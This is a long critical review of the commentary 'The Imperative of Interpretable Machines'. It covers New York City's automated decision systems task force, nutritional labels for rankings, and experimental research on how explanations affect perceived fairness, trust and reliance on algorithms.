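# "The Imperative of Interpretable Machines" by Julia Stoyanovich, Jay Van Bavel and Tessa West

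## What does the commentary argue, and what prompted it?

*The imperative of interpretable machines* is a three-page commentary by Julia Stoyanovich, Jay Van Bavel and Tessa West, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2020. Stoyanovich is a computer scientist, Van Bavel and West are social psychologists, and all three were at New York University. They write about automated decision systems (ADS), which process data about people to make decisions about them or help officials do so. Examples include programs that score loan applicants or rank résumés for recruiters. They argue that people must be able to understand these systems and, if necessary, contest their results, and that computer scientists need psychologists' help to make this possible. They report no experiment or data of their own. The commentary consists of an argument, three guiding questions, and a box of sixteen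 more detailed questions for researchers to answer.

### The New York task force

The commentary was prompted by New York City's Local Law 49 of 2018, which required the mayor to convene a task force on the automated decision systems that city agencies use. It was the first such body in the United States. One of its six jobs was to recommend a procedure for people to request and receive an explanation of a decision that affected them and was made with the help of such a system. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) published its report that November, five months before the commentary appeared. For explanations, it recommended an online portal for the public's questions and guidelines for agencies on how to reply, but it left a new city office to decide what a reply should contain.

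Stoyanovich was a member of the task force. Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed her in May 2018, and the report lists her among its contributors. The commentary cites the report but doesn't mention her membership. She thought the work was going badly while it was under way, and in April 2019 she and a fellow member, the Cornell information scientist Solon Barocas, took their complaints to the city's legislators. Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, reported that after numerous requests the city had not identified a single system to the task force advising on them. They also described "ADS Cards", forms on which the developers and operators of a system would give specific details about it. The task force had made some progress on these before the city had it abandon them, for reasons the two members still found unclear.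 The research they cited behind the cards included Stoyanovich's own work on labels for rankings, which reappears in the commentary as the proposed remedy.

The city eventually produced examples from four departments, but the final report names none of the systems, as PoliticsNY pointed out in *Governing by Algorithms* (2019). Members also failed to agree on what an ADS was. The law's definition covered any computerised algorithm that helps someone make a decision, and the task force noted that, read literally, this included a spreadsheet with a summation formula. Stoyanovich told PoliticsNY that the city could have done more from the beginning to give members access to the systems, but that the report represented "significant progress". Another member, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, thought the report could have been written without convening a task force, WNYC reported in *New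 York City Created A Task Force To Study How It Uses Algorithms*.

Stoyanovich and colleagues observe that lawmakers often start with the government's own use of technology because, "at least in theory", an organisation's goals and society's values clash less there. Given this history, the remark reads a little oddly, since one of the three had just spent eighteen months learning how it works in practice.

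### From mistrust to psychology

The task force did agree on principles. The city should use ADS where they promote innovation and efficiency, reduce the potential for harm, and promote fairness, equity, accountability and transparency. The commentary's argument begins from the distance between principles like these and an actual policy. How can a city get from one to the other, its authors ask, when the public seems not to trust the government to manage AI in the public's interest? (They call this lack of trust "apparent" and cite no survey for it.)

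Stoyanovich, Van Bavel and West argue that overcoming mistrust of algorithms depends on real conversations among all the stakeholders in a decision system: the people it decides about, the officials who decide, the developers, the auditors and the regulators. Such conversations are not much use if most participants cannot follow what the system does, so the systems have to be interpretable. But researchers know remarkably little about how people judge algorithms, what makes people trust or mistrust them, and what would enable people to adopt or challenge an algorithm's decision. Computer scientists can build explanations, but behavioural scientists are needed to find out how those explanations affect the people who read them, so the two fields have to work together. Equity is also at stake, since people who distrust algorithms may miss out on any benefits the technology brings.

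Most of this is easy to accept, but the step from interpretability to trust needs evidence, because someone who understands a system may find good reasons to distrust it. Stoyanovich, Van Bavel and West recognize this possibility (one of their sixteen questions is when transparency will decrease trust), but they still write as though the result should be more trust.

"The Imperative of Interpretable Machines" defines interpretability as "allowing humans to understand and, if necessary, contest the computational process and its outcomes". A year earlier, in *Nutritional Labels for Data and Models* (2019), Stoyanovich and Bill Howe of the University of Washington had used almost the same words but included "trust", writing "understand, trust and, if necessary, contest".

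Dropping the verb changes the argument. Under the 2019 wording, a system that people understand perfectly well but distrust does not count as interpretable, so "interpretability brings trust" is true by definition and no experiment could refute it. Without the verb, it becomes a claim about cause and effect, which may be true of some systems and explanations and false of others. A system can also now qualify as interpretable when what people understand is that it is bad. Stoyanovich and colleagues do not remark on the change, and perhaps they meant little by it. They still hope interpretability will lead to trust, and they would judge a label for an algorithm partly by whether it helps create trust, a test that an honest label on a bad system ought to fail.

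### What is there to explain?

The commentary's three guiding questions are what one is explaining, to whom and for what purpose, and how one can tell that an explanation is effective. On the first, it distinguishes the outcome (the results a person, a group or the whole population gets), the logic (the rules by which the system computes a score, and what helps someone get a higher one) and the justification (why those are the rules). The idea of justification comes from Selbst and Barocas (2018), *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, a law review article whose second author is the Barocas of the task force.

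A hypothetical example shows how much these differ. An employer scores résumés by doubling an applicant's years of experience and adding her mark out of 10 on a test. Applicants need a score of 22 to get an interview. One applicant with 5 years of experience and a mark of 8 scores 18, so she doesn't get one.

The outcome explanation is that she scored 18 and needed 22. For a group, the explanation might be the share of women and the share of men who reached 22.

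The logic consists of the formula and the cut-off, and she can use them to work out what would have got her an interview. Two more years of experience would have raised her score to exactly 22, the cut-off, but a perfect test would have raised it only to 20. She can also see that nobody with fewer than six years of experience can get an interview, however well they do on the test, which the employer may not have realized.

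A justification would have to include the reasons why one year is worth two marks and why the cutoff is 22. Perhaps an analyst fitted the weights to the performance reviews of earlier employees, and perhaps a cutoff of 22 lets through about as many people as the managers have time to see. If the weights did come from those reviews, the data would also need explaining: which employees it covers, from which years, who reviewed them, and who is missing. If the firm had hardly ever hired anyone returning from a career break, for example, the analyst could learn very little from its records about how such people do.

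Selbst and Barocas use "outcome" a bit differently from the commentary. In the commentary, the outcome is just the result, and the features that raise or lower a score belong to the logic. For Selbst and Barocas, an outcome-based explanation gives the facts that mattered to a decision but leaves out the rules that made them matter. Their example is American credit law, which requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Most lenders pick these from a model form with entries such as "length of employment". Under a similar rule, the applicant above would get a letter citing too little experience and too low a test mark. Both reasons would be true, but she might respond by practising for the test, which could not have changed the result. Selbst and Barocas read the European Union's data protection regulation as tending to require information about the logic instead.

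People can know the complete formula and still not understand a result, as Stoyanovich and Goodman had pointed out in 2016 about systems that rank people or things. If the employer interviews the ten highest scorers and has no fixed cut-off, an applicant with 18 points can't tell whether that is enough without knowing the other scores. The weights also don't show which factor decides the outcome. If nearly all the applicants have five or six years of experience, experience hardly separates them, and the test determines who gets an interview despite its smaller weight. One needs both the formula and the data to see this.

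Selbst and Barocas argue that knowing a model's full logic isn't enough, because people who see a rule tend to supply the justification themselves, out of intuition. Sometimes this works very well. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting complications from pneumonia had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows what asthma is can tell that something has gone wrong. Asthma patients did better because they monitored their breathing, came to hospital sooner and got closer attention. But if the model had picked out skin cancer instead, Selbst and Barocas suggest, no explanation would come to mind, and the pattern might be real or an accident of the data. Intuition can also lead people to accept a rule because it sounds sensible, as "two points per year of experience" does. Their remedy is to ask what the people who built the model were trying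 to achieve, what constraints they worked under, and which options they considered and turned down. Answering those questions takes documents written during development, which studying the finished model can't replace.

### The training data

Stoyanovich and colleagues extend the demand for justification to data. Many algorithms learn their rules from records of the past, called training data, and the same algorithm can make different predictions and different kinds of mistakes when trained on different datasets. Justifying the rules therefore means explaining why someone chose and collected these data and not others. The authors also want developers to publish the data's statistical properties and explain how the data were produced, so that others can judge whether they suit the task.

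Their example is predictive policing, for which they cite Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). Lum and Isaac took an algorithm that the vendor PredPol had published in a peer-reviewed journal, which uses only the type, place and time of past crimes and no information about race. They ran it on drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, had recorded, and noted which parts of the city it would have flagged for extra policing on each day of 2011. They also estimated actual drug use across the city from a national health survey. Drug use was fairly even, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The algorithm would have sent police back to the places they already went, and Black residents would have come under targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups used drugs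 at similar rates.

Lum and Isaac then added a simulation in which officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they fed those extra crimes back into the algorithm. It predicted a steadily higher likelihood of crime in the places it had already targeted.

Anyone could inspect the algorithm, which did not use race, but reading it would have revealed no problem because the problem was in the arrest records. This supports the commentary's argument that transparency about the algorithm alone is insufficient. However, "The Imperative of Interpretable Machines" says that predictive policing algorithms "often" reproduce historical bias, while the study covers only one algorithm, one city and one type of crime, in a reconstruction rather than a deployment. The study also assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum acknowledged in *Predictive Policing Reinforces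 Police Bias*, a summary for her organisation HRDAG.

The commentary also overstates its case when it says it is impossible to know how an algorithm will behave without access to the training data. This is true before the algorithm is trained, but afterward an auditor can test it on made-up cases and observe its behavior without seeing the data. Such tests can't show the auditor why the model behaves as it does, which a justification needs to explain.

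### To whom, and why?

Stoyanovich and colleagues write that most research on interpretability has served the people who design, develop and test the software. It has focused less on three other groups: members of the public affected by the decisions; the doctors, judges and admissions officers who make decisions and take responsibility for them; and the auditors, policymakers and regulators who check a system against the law and social norms.

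The applicant with 18 points would like to know what would get her an interview next time. The recruiter needs to know when to overrule the score, such as when a candidate has three outstanding years. A regulator may only want to know how often different groups reach 22. One document is unlikely to suit all three. Stoyanovich, Van Bavel and West argue that psychology matters too, because what people make of an explanation also depends on their group identities, whether the procedure seems fair to them, and whether they think a machine should be making that sort of decision.

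### Nutritional labels

The commentary proposes a label for data and models, like the one on packaged food: short, standard, and meant to help with a particular decision rather than tell the reader everything. The idea goes back to Stoyanovich and Goodman's work on rankings. Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018) presented a working version in *A Nutritional Label for Rankings*. Their web tool, Ranking Facts, takes a table of data and a scoring formula and produces a label for the resulting ranking. They wanted the label to come from whoever makes the ranking because, although outsiders can audit or reverse-engineer an algorithm, that puts the work on users, and the vendor is in a better position to explain it.

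A label consists of several panels, each with a summary and a more detailed view:

- Recipe gives the scoring method, for instance each attribute with its weight.
- Ingredients lists the attributes that in fact go with a high rank, in order of importance. These need not be the ones in the Recipe.
- Stability shows whether small changes would reshuffle the list. One version fits a line to the scores and counts the ranking as unstable if the slope is 0.25 or lower, because neighbours with nearly equal scores can easily swap places.
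- Fairness runs statistical tests, by three different measures, of how a chosen group fares in the ranking.
- Diversity compares the mix of categories in the top ten with the mix in the whole list.

The demonstration ranked American computer science departments. Its formula included scores on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate study, so the Recipe listed the GRE. But the GRE did not seem to matter. The detailed view showed that the range and median of GRE scores were much the same in the top ten as overall, so the scores did little to tell departments apart. The Diversity panel showed that every department in the top ten was large. Readers could not have learned either fact from the formula alone.

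For the résumé system, a label of this kind would cover the logic and a good part of the outcomes, but not the reason a year of experience is worth two marks. Ranking Facts has no panel for justification or for the source of the data, so the commentary is calling for labels that go beyond the existing tool. Stoyanovich and Howe's 2018 blog post *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models* describes some of what these labels would involve. In that post, the label accompanies a dataset in a form that other software can read, and changes with each processing step. If an analyst joins two datasets, their labels have to be combined too, which can be tricky because a group may be well represented in each dataset but scarce in the joined records.

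Other researchers had proposed labels that people write by hand. Stoyanovich and colleagues want the computation itself to generate the labels, automatically or nearly so, and this is what they mean by "interpretability by design". The phrase could be confused with a stricter position held by Rudin (2018), who argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, for such decisions, developers should use only models whose own workings people can follow, because a separate explanation of a black box can never be completely faithful to it. Stoyanovich and colleagues don't require this of the model, so a label could be attached to one that nobody can follow.

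The last of the three questions is whether labels would work. Stoyanovich, Van Bavel and West acknowledge that food labels are not an entirely encouraging precedent, because calorie counts do not always change what people eat. They borrow an explanation from George Loewenstein, who compared a $3 Big Mac with 540 calories to a chicken sandwich with 360 calories at about the same price. Someone short of money may understand the label and reasonably choose the Big Mac, which provides around 180 calories per dollar rather than 120, even though the label's designers intended the opposite.

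Stoyanovich, Van Bavel and West call for experiments to test whether people understand the label and which explanations enable them to make an informed decision, change their behaviour or challenge a result. They also ask whether having to produce a label might lead programmers to alter the algorithm, which could happen even if no applicant read the label.

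## What does social psychology add to the argument?

The commentary draws on psychological research into procedural justice, social identity and moral cognition (how people judge right and wrong). Stoyanovich and colleagues offer all three as reasons to make machines interpretable. But each is also a reason someone might distrust a machine. An explanation helps only if the distrust comes from not knowing how the machine works, and in much of the research it has other causes.

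### Procedural justice

Stoyanovich and colleagues write that people will accept outcomes that may not benefit them if they see the process as fair, and that this holds in hiring, legal disputes and attitudes to the police. The idea goes back to the psychologists John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who linked fairness to control. People find a decision fairer if they had a say in the evidence or can get the result changed. Later researchers added other factors, such as clear rules and an explanation of the result.

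Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested several of these elements on Spliddit, a website that divides goods among people according to mathematical definitions of fairness. In 23 groups, 71 people used an interface that explained in what sense the algorithm was fair, showed its inputs and results, and let the group change the division. The explanation alone did not make the division seem fairer. Seeing the inputs and results sometimes raised perceived fairness and sometimes lowered it. Only the chance to change the division consistently raised perceived fairness, partly because people discovered the limits of any division when they tried to improve on it.

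*Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (Lee and Baykal, 2017) helps explain why the description had a weak effect. About a third of participants thought that divisions by provably fair algorithms were less than fair, often because the algorithms left out other ideas of fairness, and explaining a definition to people who reject it will not persuade them.

Kizilcec got the idea for the experiment in *How Much Information?* (2016) from a class in which some students had harsher graders than others. The instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, which reassured the students, but they got upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades. Kizilcec tested something similar on 103 people in an online course who had graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh, generous or inaccurate graders. Some students saw only their final grade, some also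 read a short explanation of the adjustment, and some saw the raw grades as well. Kizilcec then asked how fair and accurate the grading was, how well they understood it and how much they trusted their peers, and averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

| What students saw | Trust if the grade was lower than expected | Trust if it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
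| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Kizilcec concludes that some transparency restores disappointed people's trust and too much reduces it again. This may be right, but the gap in the first row closes in the second both because disappointed students trusted the system 0.70 points more and because the others trusted it 0.48 points less. Kizilcec tested the gap within each row but did not separately test disappointed students' rise from 3.02 to 3.72, and each row had only 30 to 39 students. The account of the procedure also presented the adjustment as a way of removing bias, so it gave students some justification for the rule as well as the rule itself.

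Kizilcec's disappointed students may have differed from the others to begin with, for example by overrating their essays. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, avoided this problem by assigning outcomes at random. They told 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, that an algorithm would judge whether they qualified for a status that gives access to better-paid work. In fact there was no algorithm. Workers told they had failed rated the process about 1.0 point less fair on a seven-point scale than those told they had passed. Wang and colleagues also varied the description of the procedure: who had built the algorithm, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, whether the organisation published details, and whether staff reviewed the decisions. Together, these differences in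 description explained less than 1% of the variation in fairness ratings.

This doesn't refute the commentary's claim, which concerns people who already see the process as fair. But it makes the claim less useful, because if losing makes a process look unfair, the people who most need persuading are also the hardest to persuade. (The descriptions were short, and Wang and colleagues allow that they may have been too weak to have much effect.)

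A right to contest the decision seems to do more for perceived fairness than an explanation does. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a story about Kim, whose loan application had been rejected by a bank. The story's 24 versions differed in whether Kim got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the algorithm, whether Kim could contest the decision through one of two kinds of appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Explanations improved people's view of the information Kim had received. The right to contest improved their view of the procedure, which was the better predictor of how fair they found the process overall. Human oversight had no detectable effect. Even with a right to contest, people thought Kim had little say. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating of Kim's say rose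 from −1.84 to −0.81 with one kind of appeal and −0.65 with the other.

Oversight may have made no difference because the human in the story stepped in only when the algorithm was unsure. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave the human a larger role. After interviewing 21 people who let out holiday homes, they surveyed 223 others about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. When the AI only flagged homes and a human made the final decision, people rated the decision-maker as more able and more benevolent, and the process as fairer, than when the AI did everything. They still rated the decision-maker's benevolence below the midpoint of the scale. Whether the AI used fixed rules or probabilities did not by itself affect how people rated the decision-maker's integrity.

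The best evidence that explanations help comes from Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024). They showed 4,250 people in Germany decisions about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and admission to a master's programme. Some participants read no reasons, some read only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, and some read the general criteria. Others also read how the criteria applied to the applicant, or what would have changed the result. Decisions seemed fairer with reasons about the individual case than with general reasons or none, whether a human or a machine had decided. So it may matter a good deal whether a label only states a formula or also shows an applicant how it produced her score.

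### The schools and Harvard

The commentary illustrates procedural justice with two disputes over admissions. In 2019 Stuyvesant, New York's most selective public high school, offered Black students only 7 of its 895 places. Stoyanovich and colleagues treat this as similar to the case of Harvard, where they complain of a lack of transparency, but few admissions rules are easier to explain than Stuyvesant's. A 1971 state law bases admission on a competitive exam. Applicants list the schools they want, and the city assigns places in order of score until they run out. Applicants know that the exam decides, although they can't know the cut-off in advance.

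People who thought the result unjust therefore understood how it had come about. They objected to letting one test decide, to children's unequal chances of preparing for it, or to the result itself. Mayor de Blasio wanted to abolish the exam, and many Asian American families, whose children won most of the places, fought to keep it. If anything was missing, it was an agreed justification. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that people who want to contest a decision need the reasons for building and using the system. For Stuyvesant, those would be the reasons for relying on one exam, and families could read them and still disagree.

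Harvard is a better example of opacity. Admissions officers weighed grades, activities, recommendations, impressions of character and, for some applicants, race, and no applicant could have worked out the result from outside. Students for Fair Admissions sued in 2014, arguing that the university discriminated against Asian Americans. The lawsuit revealed years of admissions data and many details of how officers rated applicants. Two lower courts found for Harvard, but in June 2023 the Supreme Court held its use of race unlawful. Disclosure gave both sides better evidence but did not bring them to agree. One of the majority's objections was that the aims Harvard gave as justification, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to tell whether the use of race served them.

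### Group identity

The exam looked fair to some families and unfair to others who understood it equally well, and group identity may be part of the reason. Stoyanovich and colleagues write that people tend to trust members of their own group more, and will not trust a system to act in their interest if their group has no part in making decisions. They state this rather definitely, though two of the commentary's sixteen open questions are about much the same thing: whether people are more likely to think an algorithm biased if nobody from their group helped build it, and whether learning of unequal results reduces trust only when the inequality harms their own group.

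Wang and colleagues have some evidence on the second question. Half of their participants saw a table in which the algorithm made errors about equally often for every group. The other half saw unequal rates, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, or 0.7% for white and 5.8% for Hispanic workers. The unequal rates lowered fairness ratings by about 0.4 points, less than half of what failing did. If people minded only on behalf of their own group, women should have reacted more strongly than men, but there was no clear sign that they did. Nor did Black, Asian or older workers react more strongly than others. (Hispanic workers reacted less, but among so many comparisons that could easily be chance.)

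The estimates are too rough to show that people care about unfairness to others. They are compatible with women marking the biased algorithm down by nearly 0.4 points more than men did, which is as much as the average effect of the bias. The uncertainty is more than twice as large for the racial groups, and the table had no separate row for Black workers. The table also covered gender, age and race at once, so almost everyone except white men under 45 could find something in it to resent on their own account.

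Dealing with a system might affect people's fairness ratings more than seeing a table of its error rates. Yurrita and colleagues cite earlier research in which people dealt with a system repeatedly, and their fairness ratings depended on whether it favoured their group. Yurrita and colleagues left out Kim's age and gender for this reason.

Wang and colleagues compared algorithms built by an outside company with those built by the organisation's own staff. Unequal error rates lowered the algorithm's rating by about one point less when insiders had built it. They suggest that people may assume insiders had good reasons for the inequality, while an outside company may not have the workers' interests at heart. But they did not vary the builders' race, gender or politics, so this only indirectly answers the commentary's question. The same inequality lowered the rating by about half a point more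 when details of the algorithm were published.

In the commentary's political example, liberal and conservative politicians both demand that platforms such as Facebook be neutral. Stoyanovich and colleagues think the identity of the programmers can overshadow more important things, such as whether a news source is accurate. An explanation does little to help here. Someone who distrusts a search engine because of the people who work on it can learn exactly how it ranks pages and still suspect their motives. Giving the distrustful group a part in the design might help, but that would change who holds power over the system, which a label can't do.

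### Moral judgement

The commentary's example for moral cognition is driverless cars that must choose between killing their passenger and running over several pedestrians. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans about such cars in six surveys. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they would be to buy two kinds of car. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. People also said they would be less likely to buy a car if regulation required it to minimise deaths, with a median of 21, compared with 59 without the regulation.

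Bonnefon and colleagues worry that the regulation could lead to more deaths than it prevented, by delaying cars that would prevent most accidents, and the commentary repeats the point. But people in these surveys didn't want the car because they knew exactly what it would do, not because it was opaque. A perfectly interpretable car would meet the same reluctance, and a clear label might increase it by reminding every buyer what the car would do. Stoyanovich and colleagues say that the solution requires understanding social dilemmas, where self-interest conflicts with the collective interest, but they don't say what interpretability would contribute. The survey numbers deserve some caution, since they describe imaginary purchases in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues did not expect opinion to stay the same.

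The commentary adds that moral preferences about these cars "vary dramatically across cultures". Its source is *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), in which Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million answers to similar dilemmas from 233 countries and territories. Most people everywhere would rather save more lives than fewer, and the young rather than the old, but the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries that included China and Japan. So cultures differ more in how strongly people hold these preferences than in which outcomes they prefer. Opacity doesn't explain this variation or the buyers' reluctance, because two people can understand a car equally well and want different things from it.

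Opacity does matter when people compare machines with human experts, but partly because people overestimate how well they understand the experts. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues asked people how well they understood the way a human or an algorithm would assess a defendant's risk of reoffending, look for disease in an MRI scan, or choose whom to hire from a video interview. Young (2022) reports in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* that people thought they understood the human better. Participants who first had to explain how the human or the algorithm would do the task rated their understanding of both lower, but the drop was bigger for the human, and in some cases the difference between the two disappeared.

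Bonezzi's team thinks people assume that an expert's mind works like their own. When participants were asked to consider how they differed from a radiologist, they became less sure that they understood radiologists, but the same exercise with an algorithm had no such effect. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found the same illusion of understanding about doctors in experiments with 2,699 people, and concluded that it contributes to people's reluctance to use medical AI.

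Explaining the algorithm can still narrow the gap, even if the gap is partly due to a mistake. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, giving reasons about the individual case raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, and largely removed the difference between them. Bonezzi and colleagues draw a conclusion less favorable to the commentary: if an algorithm is more accurate than a person, demanding more transparency from it may do harm. Young objects that someone must first show that the algorithm is more accurate in fields such as hiring, healthcare and punishment. One could also remove the double standard by asking humans to explain their decisions more fully, since Henning and Langenbach's participants found human decisions fairer too when they came with individual reasons.

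## Does making a system interpretable lead people to trust it?

Finding a decision fair is different from trusting the system behind it, and researchers use "trust" in at least three senses. A recruiter says she trusts the résumé program when she rates it 4 out of 5 on a questionnaire. She relies on it if she interviews whomever it recommends, whatever rating she gave. Her trust is calibrated if it is high when the program deserves it and low when it doesn't, so that she follows good recommendations and overrules bad ones.

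Calibration depends on the program as well as the recruiter. If she accepts every recommendation from a program that is right 95% of the time, she will look well calibrated without exercising any judgement, though the same habit would lead her to trust a bad program blindly. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, therefore measure how much people rely on a system separately from how accurate it is.

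If we want calibrated trust, we have reason to care both about promoting trust, which is the commentary's aim, and about when transparency reduces it. Unfortunately, most of the evidence is about the other two senses of trust.

### Interpretability or accuracy

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, cite the commentary and ask whether the public cares about interpretability. They ran seven studies with 2,475 people. In two of them, with samples matched to the American and British populations by age, sex and ethnicity, participants rated how important it was for an AI to be understandable "even if it performs accurately". The average rating was 3.70 out of 5 in the United States and 3.68 in Britain. Ratings varied considerably with the AI's use. In an earlier study, the median was 5 for an AI that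 reviews parole cases and 2 for one that organises pictures.

Interpretability cost nothing in these questions. Two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, put a price on it. Participants saw a slider with a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI at one end, and a "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate" one at the other. They moved it to show what they would prefer for five uses, including hiring and the allocation of vaccines. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. Those are the same conditions under which people had rated interpretability as more important. (In the larger study, the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny.)

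The overall preference for accuracy was also mild. The averages were −0.36 and −0.32, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint of 0, so plenty of answers must have fallen on the interpretability side. The slider's ends are also odd, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well one understands it, and hardly anyone has to choose between that and a perfect black box. Nussberger and colleagues also concede that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

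Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) gave 468 participants a more realistic choice in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*. Participants played the role of someone choosing a system for medical diagnosis, hiring, lending or criminal justice. System A was 75% accurate and fully transparent, system B was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and system C was 95% accurate and not transparent. Choices split almost evenly among the three, so about a third of participants gave up 20 percentage points of accuracy for full transparency. The odds of leaning towards accuracy were nearly twice as high in medicine as in hiring or lending, but what the system was used for and the other factors in the experiment together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices.

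One of those other factors was wording. Half the participants read accuracy rates ("95% accurate") and half read error rates ("5% errors"). The wording made no clear difference to which system they chose, but those who read accuracy rates said they trusted their chosen system slightly more, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The systems were the same for both groups, so rephrasing alone can apparently raise stated trust a little.

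Both studies presented people with a trade-off that may not exist for a given system. Nussberger and colleagues write that interpretability "sometimes (but not always)" reduces accuracy, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, cite several cases in which simple, transparent models did as well as complex ones. In such cases, following Rudin's advice to use only models that people can understand does not reduce accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' own model of apartment prices was nearly as accurate with two features as with eight, but both versions were linear regressions, so the comparison is not evidence about deep learning.

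Officials can also find it convenient to say that a system is too complex to explain. Nussberger and colleagues recall a Covid-19 vaccine allocation that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Those responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", which was actually a fairly simple formula that someone had written by hand.

### Experiments on reliance

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied how people behave when they use an interpretable system, which preferences don't show. In four experiments, they had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with the help of a regression model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The simplest version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same prediction for a given apartment, so only the presentation of the model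 could explain a difference in behaviour.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they did understand it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-feature black box. In the first experiment, they said they were slightly more confident in the model (0.25 points on a five-point scale), but this difference did not recur when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

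The more worrying result came from a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. In three of the four experiments, participants who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than those who could not, though one would expect the formula to make the problem easier to spot. In the other experiment, participants had written down their own estimates before they encountered the model. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and among them the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula's numbers distracted participants from the apartment.

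Interpretability did help the experimenters. They came up with the three-bathroom apartment after seeing that the formula would overvalue bathrooms, and they say this kind of weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. They knew how regressions work and were looking for a mistake, whereas the participants were ordinary people trying to price an apartment. This is good evidence for the commentary's point that we should ask whom an explanation is for, and it suggests that the formula on a label may help an auditor more than an applicant.

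Ahn and colleagues compared two ways of earning people's trust in a system, explaining its predictions and showing whether they were right. In two experiments, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made their own predictions first, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise theirs. Some saw a chart of the features that most influenced the AI's predictions overall, some saw a chart for the particular couple, and some saw neither. Half also learned after each prediction what the couple had actually done.

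Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved from their first estimate towards the AI's prediction, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI predict 80% and moves to 60% has gone halfway and scores 0.5. Learning the outcomes raised this measure by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The four estimates for the charts were between 0.09 and 0.15, and only one was statistically distinguishable from zero. Ahn and colleagues conclude that interpretability had no robust effect on trust, which is fair, but all four estimates were positive, and a small real effect would produce similar results.

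Feedback increased reliance on the AI but did little to improve calibration. It improved predictions in the first experiment, though by less than one would expect from the rise in reliance, and had no clear effect on them in the second. Participants who learned the outcomes were more than twice as likely to overshoot the AI's prediction (21% of cases against 8%) and about twice as likely to move away from it (7% against 3%). They seem to have reacted to the latest result, abandoning the AI after a bad prediction.

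Perhaps the charts were the wrong kind of explanation. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how a case would have had to differ for the AI's answer to change. A point counterfactual gives one value, such as a floor area of 120 square metres, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 115 to 130. The 236 participants estimated house prices with an AI and saw point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, scores for each feature's importance, or no explanation. Later they chose for each house whether to predict the price themselves or let the AI do it.

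Only the people who had interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than those with no explanation. They had also made better estimates earlier in the study. Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, though they write that the results clearly show the superiority of intervals. The effect on estimates was −0.164 with intervals and −0.123 with points (lower is better); the first was statistically significant, and the second just missed the usual threshold. The advantage in reliance also disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house, and applicants facing a real system often know even less about their own files.

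### Averages over many studies

With results this mixed, it makes sense to pool them. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, nearly all of them on AI that makes predictions or recommendations rather than generating text. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. (Elsewhere in the paper they give 0.194, and they call the relationship "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. By the scale they themselves cite, it is weak.)

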